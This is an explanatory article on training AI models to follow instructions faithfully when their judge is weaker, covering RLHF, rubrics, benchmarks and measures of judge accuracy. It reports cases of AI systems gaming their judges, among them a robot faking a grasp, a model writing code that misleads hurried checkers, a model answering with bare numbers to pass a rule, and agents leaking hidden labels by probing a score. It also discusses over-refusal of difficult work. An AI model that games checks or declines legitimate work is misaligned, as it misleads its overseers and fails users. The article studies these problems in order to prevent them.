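# Training strong AI models to follow instructions faithfully when the judge is weaker

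## Checking a model that can do more than its checker

Developers teach AI models to follow instructions largely by judging their responses. A judge decides whether a response did what the user asked, or which of two responses did it better, and training then makes the approved kind of behaviour more frequent. When the judge is less capable at the task than the model, the judge can't always tell a good response from one that only looks good. Researchers study this problem mainly under the names *scalable oversight*, which mostly refers to methods that help the judge, and *weak-to-strong generalization*, which refers to getting a strong model to learn more from a weak judge than the judge's verdicts contain.

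*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI study, gives the standard example. An assistant writes a million lines of complicated code for a user, who can't tell whether the code does what they wanted or whether it is safe to run. Asking the assistant doesn't settle either question, because the user can't check its answers. In a 2023 talk on the same work, Burns contrasts this with a tiny program that takes in two, doubles it and outputs four. Anyone who reads that program can tell if it is the wrong one.

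The million lines were hypothetical in 2023, but in January 2026 the coding company Cursor described using hundreds of AI agents (models that plan and act over many steps without a person steering) to build a web browser from scratch. Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, reports that they wrote over a million lines in a thousand files in close to a week. Another agent acted as judge and decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Cursor's chief executive wrote that the browser "kind of works", according to Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*.

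Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, went through the project with its engineer and found that the agents had used an existing library for part of the page layout, which arguably conflicts with the instruction to build it "from scratch". Lin hadn't intended that, but had also never told the agents how much to write themselves, so people could disagree about whether they had followed the instruction even before reading the code. The library was easy to find because a project of this kind lists its outside libraries in one file. A bad shortcut somewhere in the million lines of code would be harder to find because no file would list it.

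### Three separate questions

It helps to separate three questions. The first is whether the model followed the instruction faithfully. *Faithful instruction following* means doing what the user's instructions ask in letter and in intent, including where nobody checks, so whether a response is faithful doesn't depend on whether anyone can verify it. The second is whether the judge can tell. The third is whether training on the judge's verdicts makes the model better at following instructions or only better at satisfying the judge.

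A robot hand shows how the answers can diverge. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a system in which people watched pairs of short video clips and picked the one closer to the goal. One robot was supposed to grasp an object. It learned instead to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The robot had not done the task, the evaluators couldn't see that from where the camera stood, and training on their verdicts rewarded the pose. This is *gaming the judge*: raising the judge's score without following the instruction better. (It requires no intent to deceive. A pose that earns approval becomes more common, and that is enough.)

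The engineers fixed this one by adding thick lines to the scene, which made depth easier for the judge to see. They could do so because they already knew what a real grasp looks like, but the user with a million lines of code has no equivalent knowledge.

### The elicitation hypothesis

Burns and colleagues start from the idea that a model that can write complicated code should also be able to tell whether that code does what the user asked. The weak judge then only has to *elicit* this ability, which means getting the model to use it. It doesn't have to teach the model how to write good code, which it could hardly do. They list faithful instruction following among the capabilities worth eliciting, along with honesty and code security. In the best case, developers could turn the elicited ability into a judge strong enough to train with.

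This combines two hypotheses. The first is that the model's internal processing contains information about whether the response fits the request, in a form that a little training can bring out. That seems plausible because checking is often easier than doing, but it isn't guaranteed. A model might write code fluently and still have no good representation of what this particular user meant.

Evidence on the first hypothesis is mixed. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models graded the individual steps of their own solutions to hard mathematics problems, and human annotators decided which steps were correct. On all but a few problems, each model graded a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. This is encouraging, but the bar is fairly low, because a checker that approved every step would score exactly the share written correctly. Exceeding that share means the model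 catches some of its own errors without raising too many false alarms. *The Future of Facts* (2026), however, cites documented cases in which the ability to generate exceeds the ability to verify.

The second hypothesis is that training on a weak judge's verdicts will bring the knowledge out. This could easily be false even if the first hypothesis is true, because the strong model might learn to predict what the judge would say, including its mistakes. Burns admits in the talk to having conflicting intuitions about this. It seems natural for a model to learn to give its own best answer, but the training rewards it for imitating the judge. Whether elicitation works therefore has to be tested, and the results may well differ from task to task.

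### How verdicts become training

A language model begins with *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. Nobody has to judge its outputs at this stage, which is one reason its abilities can outgrow those of its later supervisors. The resulting *base model* has broad knowledge but follows instructions poorly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows a base model completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model correctly gives George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and a convention on plant varieties.

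Elicitation draws on pretraining. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that, under assumptions about the geometry of the learning problem, a strong model can surpass its weak judge if pretraining has placed it in a favourable starting region. Its improvement then levels off at a limit set by the judge's bias.

Next comes *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. In instruction fine-tuning the model imitates examples of good responses to requests. Preference training uses comparisons instead: judges see two or more responses to the same request and say which they prefer. Having people score every response during training would cost far too much, so developers fit a *reward model*, a second model that predicts which response the judges would prefer. In the usual form it gives each response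 a number *r*, and the predicted probability that the judge prefers response A to response B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If two responses have equal scores, the judge is equally likely to choose either, and if response A scores 2 higher, it has about an 88% chance of being chosen. Fitting adjusts the scores until these predictions match the judges' recorded choices as closely as possible. In *reinforcement learning*, the main model then produces many responses, the reward model scores each one, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It can take very little of the judge's time. For example, OpenAI's 2017 system learned to do a backflip from about 900 judgements, which took a person less than an hour.

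The formula includes only the judges' choices and has no term for whether response A did what the user asked. Reinforcement learning adds no information about what the user wanted. Fine-tuning on examples also depends on someone's judgment, but at an earlier step, because whoever writes or selects the examples has to recognise a good one. Burns and colleagues say that both kinds of training assume high-quality human supervision.

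Developers can sometimes replace the reward model with an automatic check, such as a known answer to a maths problem or a set of tests for a program. Lambert treats this as a separate, newer kind of training with "verifiable rewards". It removes the need to judge each response, but somebody still has to write a check that tests what the user asked for. It is straightforward to compare a browser's rendering of a page with a reference picture, but to check for "from scratch", someone has to decide what the user meant by it.

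Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured what can happen when a model is trained on poor verdicts. As a stand-in for hurried human checking, they rewarded a small coding model for writing programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. Ten students with Python experience then had ten minutes per program to decide whether it was correct, and they could write and run their own tests. Training raised the share of programs the students approved by 14.3 percentage points but barely changed the share that worked. On problems the model got wrong both before and after training, the students accepted 29.6% of its programs before training and 47.9% after.

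These judges were weak mainly because they were short of time. They were competent programmers, and the model was small, with about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The reward also drew on correct answers, because its two tests came from the real test set, but two tests were too few. When the researchers rewarded full correctness instead, the model was correct more often and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came from the verdicts rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

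### The standard experiment

The real problem is hard to study directly because scoring the result requires correct verdicts, and anyone who could supply those wouldn't need the weak judge. Burns and colleagues got around this by scaling both parties down. A small language model stands in for the human overseer and a larger one for the model that people can't fully check, while the experimenters hold the correct verdicts, called the *ground truth*. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) calls the phenomenon in its title a "workhorse" for studying supervision by less capable models.

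1. Fine-tune the small model on ground truth for some task. This is the weak judge, and its accuracy on test examples is the floor.
2. Have the weak judge label a fresh set of examples. Its verdicts, errors included, are the *weak labels*.
3. Fine-tune the large model on the weak labels only, and measure this student's accuracy against ground truth.
4. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on ground truth. Its accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of the best the large model can do at the task.

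Correct answers thus help produce the judge, the ceiling and the final score, but the student does not train on them. They still influence the student indirectly, because Burns and colleagues checked students against them many times while choosing methods. To limit this, they kept GPT-4 (their largest model) and about half of the language tasks out of that process.

Labels leaked more directly in a 2026 experiment, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked AI agents to invent better methods for training a four-billion-parameter student with a half-billion-parameter judge. They removed all the labels from the agents' workspace, but the agents could still submit predictions and receive a score. The agents worked out that they could find a true label by changing a single answer and checking whether the score rose or fell.

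The judge in this design can be much weaker than the student. At the extreme, Burns and colleagues used a judge at the level of GPT-2, a 2019 model that wrote passable paragraphs, to supervise GPT-4. Their students nearly always did better than their judges, but by much less when predicting which chat response people would prefer, the task closest to judging whether a model followed instructions.

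### Performance gap recovered

The usual score for these experiments is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student − judge) / (ceiling − judge)

Suppose the weak judge gives the correct verdict on 60% of test examples, the student trained on its labels reaches 70%, and the ceiling is 80%. The student has gained 10 of the 20 points between the judge and the ceiling, so PGR is 0.5. PGR is 0 if the student only matches its judge, 1 if it matches the ceiling, and negative if it does worse than its judge.

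PGR does not measure how many errors remain. In the example, a student with a perfect PGR of 1 would still get one verdict in five wrong, because the ceiling model does. If the judge is 60% accurate and the ceiling 70%, a student with a PGR of 0.9 gets 31% of its verdicts wrong. If the judge is 90% accurate and the ceiling 98%, a student with a PGR of 0.25 gets 8% wrong. The second student is the better choice for anyone relying on the verdicts, despite its lower PGR.

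Average accuracy also doesn't show which examples the student gets wrong. Suppose a judge and a student each give a verdict of met or not met on 100 examples, and the judge is right on 60 and the student on 70. The student may have kept all 60 of the judge's correct verdicts and fixed only 10 of its 40 mistakes, repeating the other 30. Outside the lab, those 30 would be very hard to catch, because the student and the judge agree on them and nobody has the correct answers.

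A high PGR with small models may not carry over to other models, either. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.97 on chat preferences with the two small models. Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried another of the agents' leading methods, which had scored 0.78 with the small models, on Anthropic's publicly released Claude Sonnet 4. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise.

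The remaining errors matter more once a developer uses the student as a reward model, because reinforcement learning pushes the main model towards any response that the reward model overrates. Burns and colleagues aimed for an accurate reward model and did not run the reinforcement learning step. A high PGR on their preference task would show that weak labels can produce a better judge. Testing whether a model trained against that judge does what its users ask would require another experiment.

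## Turning an instruction into criteria that can be checked

One way to check whether a response follows an instruction is to have a program test fixed rules, such as a word limit. Another is to give the judge a *rubric*, a list of *criteria* for one request, each a single checkable requirement drawn from the instruction. The judge can also read two responses and pick the one it prefers, as in RLHF.

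To compare these, imagine a woman who is about to open a shop with a business partner. She gives a model the 40-page lease and this request:

> Summarise this lease for my business partner in at most 150 words. Don't use legal jargon. If the landlord can end the lease early, start with that.

The request contains a format limit, a prohibition and a condition. Its purpose, which she didn't state because it is obvious, is to help the partner decide whether to sign. Suppose this lease lets the landlord end it with six months' notice, and the rent doubles after the first year.

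### Rules that a program checks

A program should check the word limit, because it counts without error and makes a weak judge as reliable here as a strong one. The prohibition on jargon is harder to check. A program can search for words like "hereinafter", but some jargon consists of ordinary words, such as "quiet enjoyment", which means a tenant's right to use the property without interference. A simple rule can't check the condition, because someone has to understand the lease to know whether the condition applies.

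IFEval, a 2023 benchmark, tests only rules that a short program can check, such as word counts and required keywords. *LIFT* (2026) lists IFEval as having 541 prompts, each with one to three rules. IFBench, from the research institute Ai2, adds 58 new kinds of rule and keeps its training rules separate from its test rules, so a model can't do well just by practising the test rules.

Such rules can be hard to follow even though they are easy to check. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) placed one to three IFBench rules in conversations of four to ten user turns. The best of 14 models met all the rules in 48.4% of conversations, although the researchers had kept only tasks that a strong model could solve within eight tries.

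Neither IFEval nor IFBench checks whether the response answers the request. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that IFEval scores can overstate ability, because a model that always output "AAA" would satisfy some of the rules. The paper also cites a finding that rewording the prompts lowers IFEval scores by up to 61.8%.

Leading models sometimes satisfy a rule with a nearly empty answer. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a request that it answered well, scoring 9.33 out of 10 on average from three model judges. They then added a rule that the response must include exactly five numbers. The model returned only "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and its quality score fell to 2.00, but it still got full credit under IFBench's check. A proper explanation containing five numbers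 would also have met the rule. Across the models they compared, those that met more of the rules tended to answer the requests worse.

### Rubrics

A rubric can include requirements that depend on meaning. A literal one for the lease request would have three criteria:

1. Is the summary at most 150 words long?
2. Is it free of legal jargon?
3. If the lease lets the landlord end it early, does the summary start with that?

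InFoBench applied this approach to 500 instructions, breaking them down into 2,250 yes-or-no requirements. Xu and colleagues used both programs and model judges. They had a model write rubrics with 10,003 criteria in total, of which programs checked 2,044 and model judges checked the rest.

The judge no longer has to weigh the whole response at once, but it still has to be capable of deciding each criterion. For the third one it must find the right clause in a 40-page lease. (Model judges are far from perfect at such decisions: on a set of disputed criteria, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RubricEval*, measured 56% balanced accuracy for the widely used judge GPT-4o, where guessing gives 50%.)

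*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas et al., 2026) recommends putting the answer into any criterion that depends on a fact. The third criterion would become "Does the summary start with the landlord's right to end the lease with six months' notice?" A judge who has never seen the lease can check that. This helps a weak judge a lot, but it works only because the rubric's writer has already found the correct answer. Including the answer also avoids "if" criteria, which a judge might not know how to score when the condition doesn't hold.

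### Meeting every criterion and failing the user

Now suppose the model returns this summary:

> The landlord can end the lease early with six months' notice. The shop comes with two parking spaces and a storage room. We can open from 7 am to 10 pm every day and put one sign above the door. We have to repaint the inside every five years and keep the back entrance clear.

The summary is short, avoids jargon and starts with the right fact, so it meets all three criteria. But it leaves out that the rent doubles after a year. The partner could sign relying on this summary and regret it, so the model has followed the request literally but missed its intent.

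A fourth criterion, "Does the summary give the rent and its increase after the first year?", would catch the omission. But the user wouldn't know to add it, because she hasn't read the lease, which is why she asked for a summary.

Mehta and colleagues give a case where the context reveals the intent. A user asks for help improving their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article they are reading in Spanish. A rubric based on the words alone would reward lists of beginner vocabulary. Their rubric writers therefore read several model responses first, restate in their own words what the user wants and why, and only then write criteria. (The researchers work at Surge AI, which sells expert-written data, so the company has an interest in the conclusion that experts should write rubrics.)

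The writers also test each criterion on a model judge. They edit a response so that the correct verdict changes, and check that the judge's verdict changes too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge counted "his heart" as a violation. The writers fixed this by defining alliteration as the repetition of initial stressed consonant sounds.

This works when the rubric writer understands the purpose of the instruction. If the writer knows as little about leases as the judge does, the rubric will omit the rent increase and nobody will notice. A strong model could draft the rubric instead, but then the criteria for success would come from the model being tested, or one much like it.

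### An overall preference

Suppose a second summary also starts with the landlord's right to end the lease, and mentions the doubled rent, but is 170 words long. A judge who understands the purpose would probably prefer it to the first summary. No one would have to write a criterion about rent, and comparing the two summaries would make it easier to notice that the first leaves the rent out.

A preference can therefore reflect intent that no rubric covers. But the judge has to notice every relevant difference and decide how much each one matters. A judge who hasn't read the lease can't tell whether the doubled rent is real or the model made it up. And if both summaries leave the rent out, comparing them won't reveal the omission.

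When a judge compares two summaries, a verdict of "I prefer the second" contains very little information. If the second summary broke the word limit, the verdict doesn't record that, and training on many such verdicts could teach a model that word limits don't matter. The verdict also doesn't show whether either summary was acceptable, because the judge picks one even when both fail the user.

Irrelevant features can also sway a judge's choice. Xu and colleagues cite earlier findings that model judges favour longer responses and whichever response comes first, and that they may favour their own writing. Researchers can test for such weaknesses with pairs in which one response follows the instruction and the other subtly departs from it. LLMBar, a benchmark from 2023, uses pairs of this kind. Pan and colleagues describe it as the first to test judges of instruction following.

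### AdvancedIF

Meta's AdvancedIF (He, Li and colleagues, November 2025) is a large rubric benchmark built around realistic conversations. Human experts wrote all the prompts and rubrics for its 1,645 dialogues, which fall into three groups.

| What the model must follow | Dialogues | Average criteria | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complex single request | 402 | 7.44 | 1.00 |
| Instructions carried over from earlier turns | 736 | 6.08 | 7.69 |
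| A system prompt | 507 | 9.81 | 11.21 |

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that applies to the whole conversation and usually comes from the company that runs the service. The other two groups include prohibitions, conditions and requests that the model can meet only by recalling something the user said earlier. The experts kept only prompts on which a model's final response had failed, so the dialogues are harder than typical use.

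The same person wrote each prompt and its rubric, which reduces the risk that the rubric misses what the user meant. Outside a benchmark, someone other than the user often writes the rubric.

One of the paper's sample rubrics is for a list of hikes in the Ozarks. Its seven criteria include the number of hikes, their order from shortest to longest, the format of the headings, and the replacement of two trails from an earlier answer. In the paper's example verdict, a response meets six of the criteria, but its headings are bold and lack the italics and underlining the user wanted. The response fails because it must meet every criterion to pass.

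Under this rule, small failure rates add up. If a model met each criterion 97% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass a rubric with eight criteria only 78% of the time. The rule suits a user who needs everything they asked for, but a wrong heading style fails a response just as a wrong list of hikes does.

The hiking rubric also has no criterion for whether the walking times are true. The worked verdict only notes that every hike includes a time and that the list is in order, so plausible but wrong times might well pass. He and colleagues deliberately kept factual accuracy out of the benchmark so that it would measure instruction following alone. That makes sense for a benchmark, but someone planning a day in the hills needs both. (They also use rubrics of this kind as a training reward, with a model writing the criteria.)

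### Current scores

At launch, the judge was o3-mini, a small reasoning model weaker than the best models it graded, and GPT-5 had the top score, 77.9%. Scores have risen since. In the table below, the figures for AdvancedIF and τ³-Banking come from *APEX Benchmarks*, a site run by Mercor, which sells expert-written data. The figures for the other three benchmarks come from Surge AI's leaderboard page, *DAYJOB*. All are as of late 2026.

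| Benchmark | What the model must do | Top score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF | Meet every criterion in a conversation | 86.7% | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| ComplexConstraints | Meet interdependent and unstated requirements in one response | 73.7% | Gemini 4 Hydrogen |
| τ³-Banking | Resolve customers' problems under hundreds of policy documents | 59.8% | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| HANDBOOK.md | Follow a 100-page company handbook while using software tools | 52.3% | Gemini 4 Neon, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 |
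| DAYJOB: Law | Work out what a legal client needs and produce it | 41.4% | GPT-6.2 Astra |

The rise on AdvancedIF from 77.9% to 86.7% is hard to interpret because the judge changed. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* lists Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge instead of o3-mini. When Xu and colleagues had three judges score the same responses against these model-written rubrics, a model's score varied by 7.1 points on average and by up to 8.7, nearly as much as the whole rise. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so comparing models under one judge is safer than comparing scores over time. However, Gemini 3.5 Flash comes from the same company as the two top-scoring models, so even their ranking should be read with some caution.

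ComplexConstraints shows progress more clearly. It has 75 prompts with 10 to 40 criteria each, and in June 2026 the best model met every criterion on 40.4% of the prompts. If Surge AI still scores it the same way, the best result has nearly doubled within months.

The last three benchmarks in the table test agents. In τ³-Banking, programs do most of the checking by looking at the bank's records and the agent's actions rather than the form of a text. An empty answer like "No. 0 1 2 3 4," would fail because it wouldn't resolve the customer's dispute. This kind of check only works when the result leaves a record and someone knows in advance what that record should look like.

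An agent can fail because it never found the relevant page of the handbook or couldn't do the legal work, so the agents' lower scores don't necessarily mean that they ignore instructions more often. A pass rate doesn't separate these causes, but results on individual criteria can help to.

### Ambiguous and conflicting instructions

The lease request is ambiguous. Commercial leases commonly let the landlord end the lease if the tenant stops paying rent, so the user's condition, taken literally, is true of almost any lease. She probably meant cases where the lease ends early through no fault of hers, and a good model can act on that reading without asking. If she had uploaded two leases and written "summarise the lease", it would be better to ask which one she meant.

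Benchmarks mostly avoid unclear or contradictory requests. He et al. excluded prompts with ambiguous intentions. Xu et al. kept a task only if at least one of up to eight responses met every criterion, which removes contradictory requests. Pan et al. dropped cases on which their judges couldn't agree. These choices make the scores more reliable, but they also make a high score weak evidence of how a model handles an unclear request. Agents seem to handle such requests inconsistently. Mercor (2026) ran agents several times on the same office tasks and named their tendency to seek clarifying information as one of three main reasons results varied between runs.

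A rubric written for clear requests can also penalise a model for asking a question when a request is ambiguous. All seven hiking criteria describe a finished list, so a model that replied with a question would fail most of them. That is fair when the request is clear, but a model trained with the same kind of rubric on ambiguous requests would learn to guess what the user meant.

The rubric's writer can prevent this by deciding beforehand whether the request needs clarification. If it doesn't, a response that asks a question instead of answering should fail. If two readings would lead to very different results and the context doesn't show which one the user meant, a question that names both readings should pass. An answer that states its assumption could also pass if a wrong guess would be easy to correct. For example, an agent could guess which of two leases to summarize, because a mistake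 would waste only a minute of the user's time, but it should ask before canceling one of two contracts.

When instructions conflict, the rubric has to specify which one takes priority. Xu and colleagues mention one benchmark for this, IHEval, which tests whether models put the system prompt ahead of the user when the two disagree. When no response can satisfy all the instructions, the model should get credit for identifying the conflict and doing the part it can. Declining the whole task should not count as following the instruction.

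Judging a refusal can be as hard as judging the work. Suppose the model replies that it can't summarize everything important in the lease in 150 words. A judge that couldn't write the summary will struggle to tell whether that is true. If it accepts every claim like this, training will teach the model to decline difficult work. If it rejects them all, the model will learn to leave things out without saying so.

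## Measuring how often the weak judge is right

Before training a model on a judge's verdicts, a developer can test the judge on a sample of real responses for which the correct verdict on each criterion is known. The developer counts how often the judge's verdicts differ from the correct ones. Ideally the responses come from the model to be trained, because a judge that catches a small model's obvious mistakes may miss a strong model's subtle ones.

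Someone has to supply the correct verdicts, so the test can only cover work that people can check with enough time or expertise. A property lawyer could probably check the lease summary against every criterion in an afternoon. A million lines of code would be much harder to check, and a judge's accuracy on short programs is only a rough guide to its accuracy on code of that length.

### Two kinds of mistake

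A judge gives a *false credit* when it marks an unmet criterion as met, and a *false rejection* when it marks a met criterion as unmet. Accuracy does not distinguish between these errors. Because models meet most criteria, a judge can also score high on accuracy by approving nearly everything.

In *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026), people labeled 653 criteria as met, partly met or unmet, and 555 of them were met. A judge that always answered "met" would therefore be right 85.0% of the time. The most accurate of the seven models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 85.8% of the time, and four of the seven never reached 85%. Those four were still more useful than a judge that always answers "met", because they caught some of the failures, but accuracy alone doesn't show this.

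*Balanced accuracy* gives the two kinds of criteria equal weight:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of met criteria approved + share of unmet criteria rejected)

A judge that approves everything scores 50%, and so does one that flips a coin. Even this measure can't distinguish a lenient judge from a harsh one, so both shares are worth reporting too.

Weak judges err mostly by marking criteria as met when they are not. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) scored judges separately on met and unmet criteria using F1, which is high only if the judge finds most criteria of that kind and is usually right when it reports one. The small model Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.80 on met criteria and 0.15 on unmet ones. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 0.91 and 0.68. A high F1 is harder to reach on unmet criteria because they made up only about a quarter of the total, but people doing the same task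 scored 0.92 and 0.74.

The judge's scores need to be compared with the human scores because people disagree too. If two careful annotators agree on only 90% of verdicts, a judge that matches one of them 90% of the time is doing about as well as a person. Low agreement between annotators can also mean the criteria are unclear. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) points out that annotators often get vague instructions and interpret them differently, so matching their verdicts is weak evidence that a judge is right.

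The sample also has to contain enough unmet criteria. With 100 of them and a false credit rate near 20%, the measured rate is uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way. If models meet 85% of criteria, finding 100 unmet ones requires labelling nearly 700 criteria.

### LLMBar

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, the first test of this kind for instruction following. LLMBar has 419 pairs of responses, and the judge has to pick the response in each pair that follows the instruction.

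A hundred of the pairs come from existing preference data, and the other 319 are adversarial. To make the largest group of adversarial pairs, the researchers took an instruction and found a similar one. A weaker model answered the original instruction, and a stronger model or a person answered the similar one. The second response is more polished but answers the wrong instruction. The researchers then discarded pairs that a set of ChatGPT-based judges mostly got right, and checked the rest by hand.

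With a simple prompt, GPT-4 picked correctly in 93.5% of the ordinary pairs but only 73.1% of the adversarial ones. The best prompt raised its accuracy on the adversarial pairs to 82.8%. Experts who independently judged a sample of the adversarial pairs agreed on 95% of them.

A reward model trained on human preferences did much worse, choosing correctly in 70% of the ordinary pairs and 38% of the adversarial ones. Random guessing would get 50%, so on the adversarial pairs the reward model tended to prefer the response that ignored the instruction.

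LLMBar is now too easy to separate good judges from very good ones: Wen, Niu and colleagues describe it as approaching saturation.

### RubricEval

LLMBar tests preferences between whole responses. RubricEval, which Pan and colleagues published in March 2026, tests verdicts on single criteria. In each of its 3,486 judgements, the judge gets an instruction, a response and one criterion. Nine open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters wrote the responses, and the failures arose naturally instead of being planted.

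Most of the labels came from models, in three steps:

1. Four judges (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version of DeepSeek V3.2) each assessed a response against its whole rubric at once. The researchers dropped every criterion on which all four agreed.
2. The same four judges took the remaining criteria one at a time and gave reasons. If all four now agreed, the criterion went into the easy set, with their shared verdict as its label.
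3. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the four judges' reasons on whatever was left and gave their own verdicts. If the two agreed, the criterion went into the hard set. If not, the researchers threw it out.

This left 2,034 easy criteria and 1,452 hard ones. Judges disagreed at first on even the easy criteria, so these scores are probably lower than the same judges would get on everyday criteria.

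| Judge | Balanced accuracy, easy set | Balanced accuracy, hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.2% | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% |
| o3-mini | 87.2% | 70.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6% | 75.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 63.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not tested | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | not tested | 72.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not tested | 83.0% |
| o3 | not tested | 84.8% |

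Claude Sonnet 4.5's low score is partly an artefact of how the hard set was chosen. The set consists of criteria on which four judges disagreed, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of those judges. GPT-4o was not one of them but scored just as low.

The bias instead favours o3, which helped set the hard labels. Yet when o3 judged alone, it agreed with only 85% of them, even though it had endorsed them after reading other judges' reasons. Gemini 3 Pro's 83% is better evidence that a strong judge can handle these cases, because Gemini took no part in the labelling.

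The labels are uncertain. Two people checked a random sample of 160 from both sets, and their verdicts matched the labels in 85% of cases. If that rate holds throughout, a judge that always agreed with those people would be marked wrong about one time in seven, so small differences between the top scores mean little.

Nearly two thirds of the criteria come from AdvancedIF, whose original judge was o3-mini. o3-mini's 70% on the hard set suggests that disputed criteria add a good deal of noise to AdvancedIF's scores. It doesn't undermine the scores as a whole, because most of AdvancedIF's criteria are less contentious than these.

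### One criterion at a time, with reasons

Pan and colleagues also varied how the judge works, using a mixed sample of easy and hard criteria.

| How the judge works | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric at once, verdicts only | 61.0% | 63.4% |
| Whole rubric at once, reasons first | 69.9% | 70.4% |
| One criterion at a time, verdict only | 69.0% | 75.5% |
| One criterion at a time, reasons first | 77.4% | 82.2% |

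Both changes help, but the table overstates the benefit of judging criteria one at a time. The easy set contains criteria on which judges, including GPT-4.1, disagreed when they saw the whole rubric but agreed when they saw the criterion alone. On the hard set, where the selection doesn't favour single criteria, the gain with reasoning was 5.2 points for Qwen and 4.2 for GPT-4.1. Judging each criterion separately also takes more calls to the judge, eight instead of one for a rubric with eight criteria.

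Asking a judge to reason before choosing can lower its accuracy when one response is more polished than the other. On LLMBar's adversarial pairs, it lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 80.8% to 76.6%. Zeng and colleagues observed that the written reasoning was often even more biased towards the more polished response.

### Longer work and stronger models

The later tests of 2026 move towards work that people struggle to check. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents RuVerBench, which has 2,458 human-labelled judgements on research reports and on records of coding agents at work. The coding records average about 49,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly seven times as long as the reports.

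On reports, the best judge scored 94.7% balanced accuracy and the human annotators 94.5%. On coding records, the best judge scored 89.4% and the humans 90.5%. The small Qwen3.5-9B scored 88.1% on reports but only 71.6% on coding records. A judge can be nearly as good as the best on one kind of work and far behind on another, which is a reason to test it on the work it will judge.

One condensed example from the paper shows how a false credit arises. An agent had standing instructions never to reveal secret keys and never to mention that rule. A user asked for a key, and the agent refused, citing the rule. The criterion was whether the agent had kept its standing instructions secret. The judge approved because the agent had refused to hand over the key, even though it had failed the criterion by citing the rule.

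Most of these tests provide little evidence about how well a weak judge can assess a much stronger model. Pan and colleagues used responses from fairly small models, and Lee and colleagues used only a four-billion-parameter model. Wen, Niu and colleagues used 16 models of varying strength and found that judges ranked responses less well when a stronger model had written them. They suggest this is because stronger models' responses are better and more alike, leaving fewer obvious mistakes to catch.

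A judge's written verdicts may also understate what it can tell. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested a model with 1.7 billion parameters on criteria for science answers. Its written verdicts had an F1 score of 0.44, averaged over met and unmet criteria. They then trained a simple classifier to read the verdict from the model's internal activity, and the score rose to 0.84. The classifier learned from GPT-4o's verdicts, which also served as the answer key, so the result shows that a tiny judge can imitate a larger one rather than that it is right. (In a human check of 600 of GPT-4o's verdicts on a separate set of general requests, weighted agreement was 91%.)

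### What the judge gets to see

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) measured how much a judge's accuracy depends on seeing the source document. Three judges decided whether 1,100 factual claims were supported by their source documents. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. The judges' balanced accuracy was between 56.5% and 58.7% without the documents and between 77.5% and 79.5% with them. Access to the documents raised balanced accuracy by about 20 points, while the choice of judge changed it by about 2.

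That experiment was about factual support. To test instruction following, they used IFEval's requests, whose rules a program can check. Two small models answered the requests, a judge reported what was wrong, and the models revised their answers. The program then counted how many rules the revised answers met.

| Feedback before revising | Rules met afterwards |
|---|---|
| (Before any revision) | 84% |
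| Report from a judge that saw only the response | 70% |
| No report, just an instruction to revise | 87% |
| Report from a judge that also saw the instruction | 88% |
| Exact list of the rules that the program found unmet | 90% |

The uninformed judge's reports led the models to fix 90 rules and break 331. In 185 of those cases, the judge had complained about a rule that the response already met. The rest were side effects of other edits. In a smaller run with three rounds of revision, the answers got worse with each round.

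A developer can easily hide part of the request from the judge by accident, for example by showing it the user's message but not the system prompt. Kumar and colleagues imitated this by removing all the rules from the request they showed the judge. One round of revision with this judge lowered the share of rules met by 8 percentage points, while a bare instruction to revise raised it by about 6 on the same responses. The test was exploratory and used only 300 responses, though two repeats gave nearly the same result.

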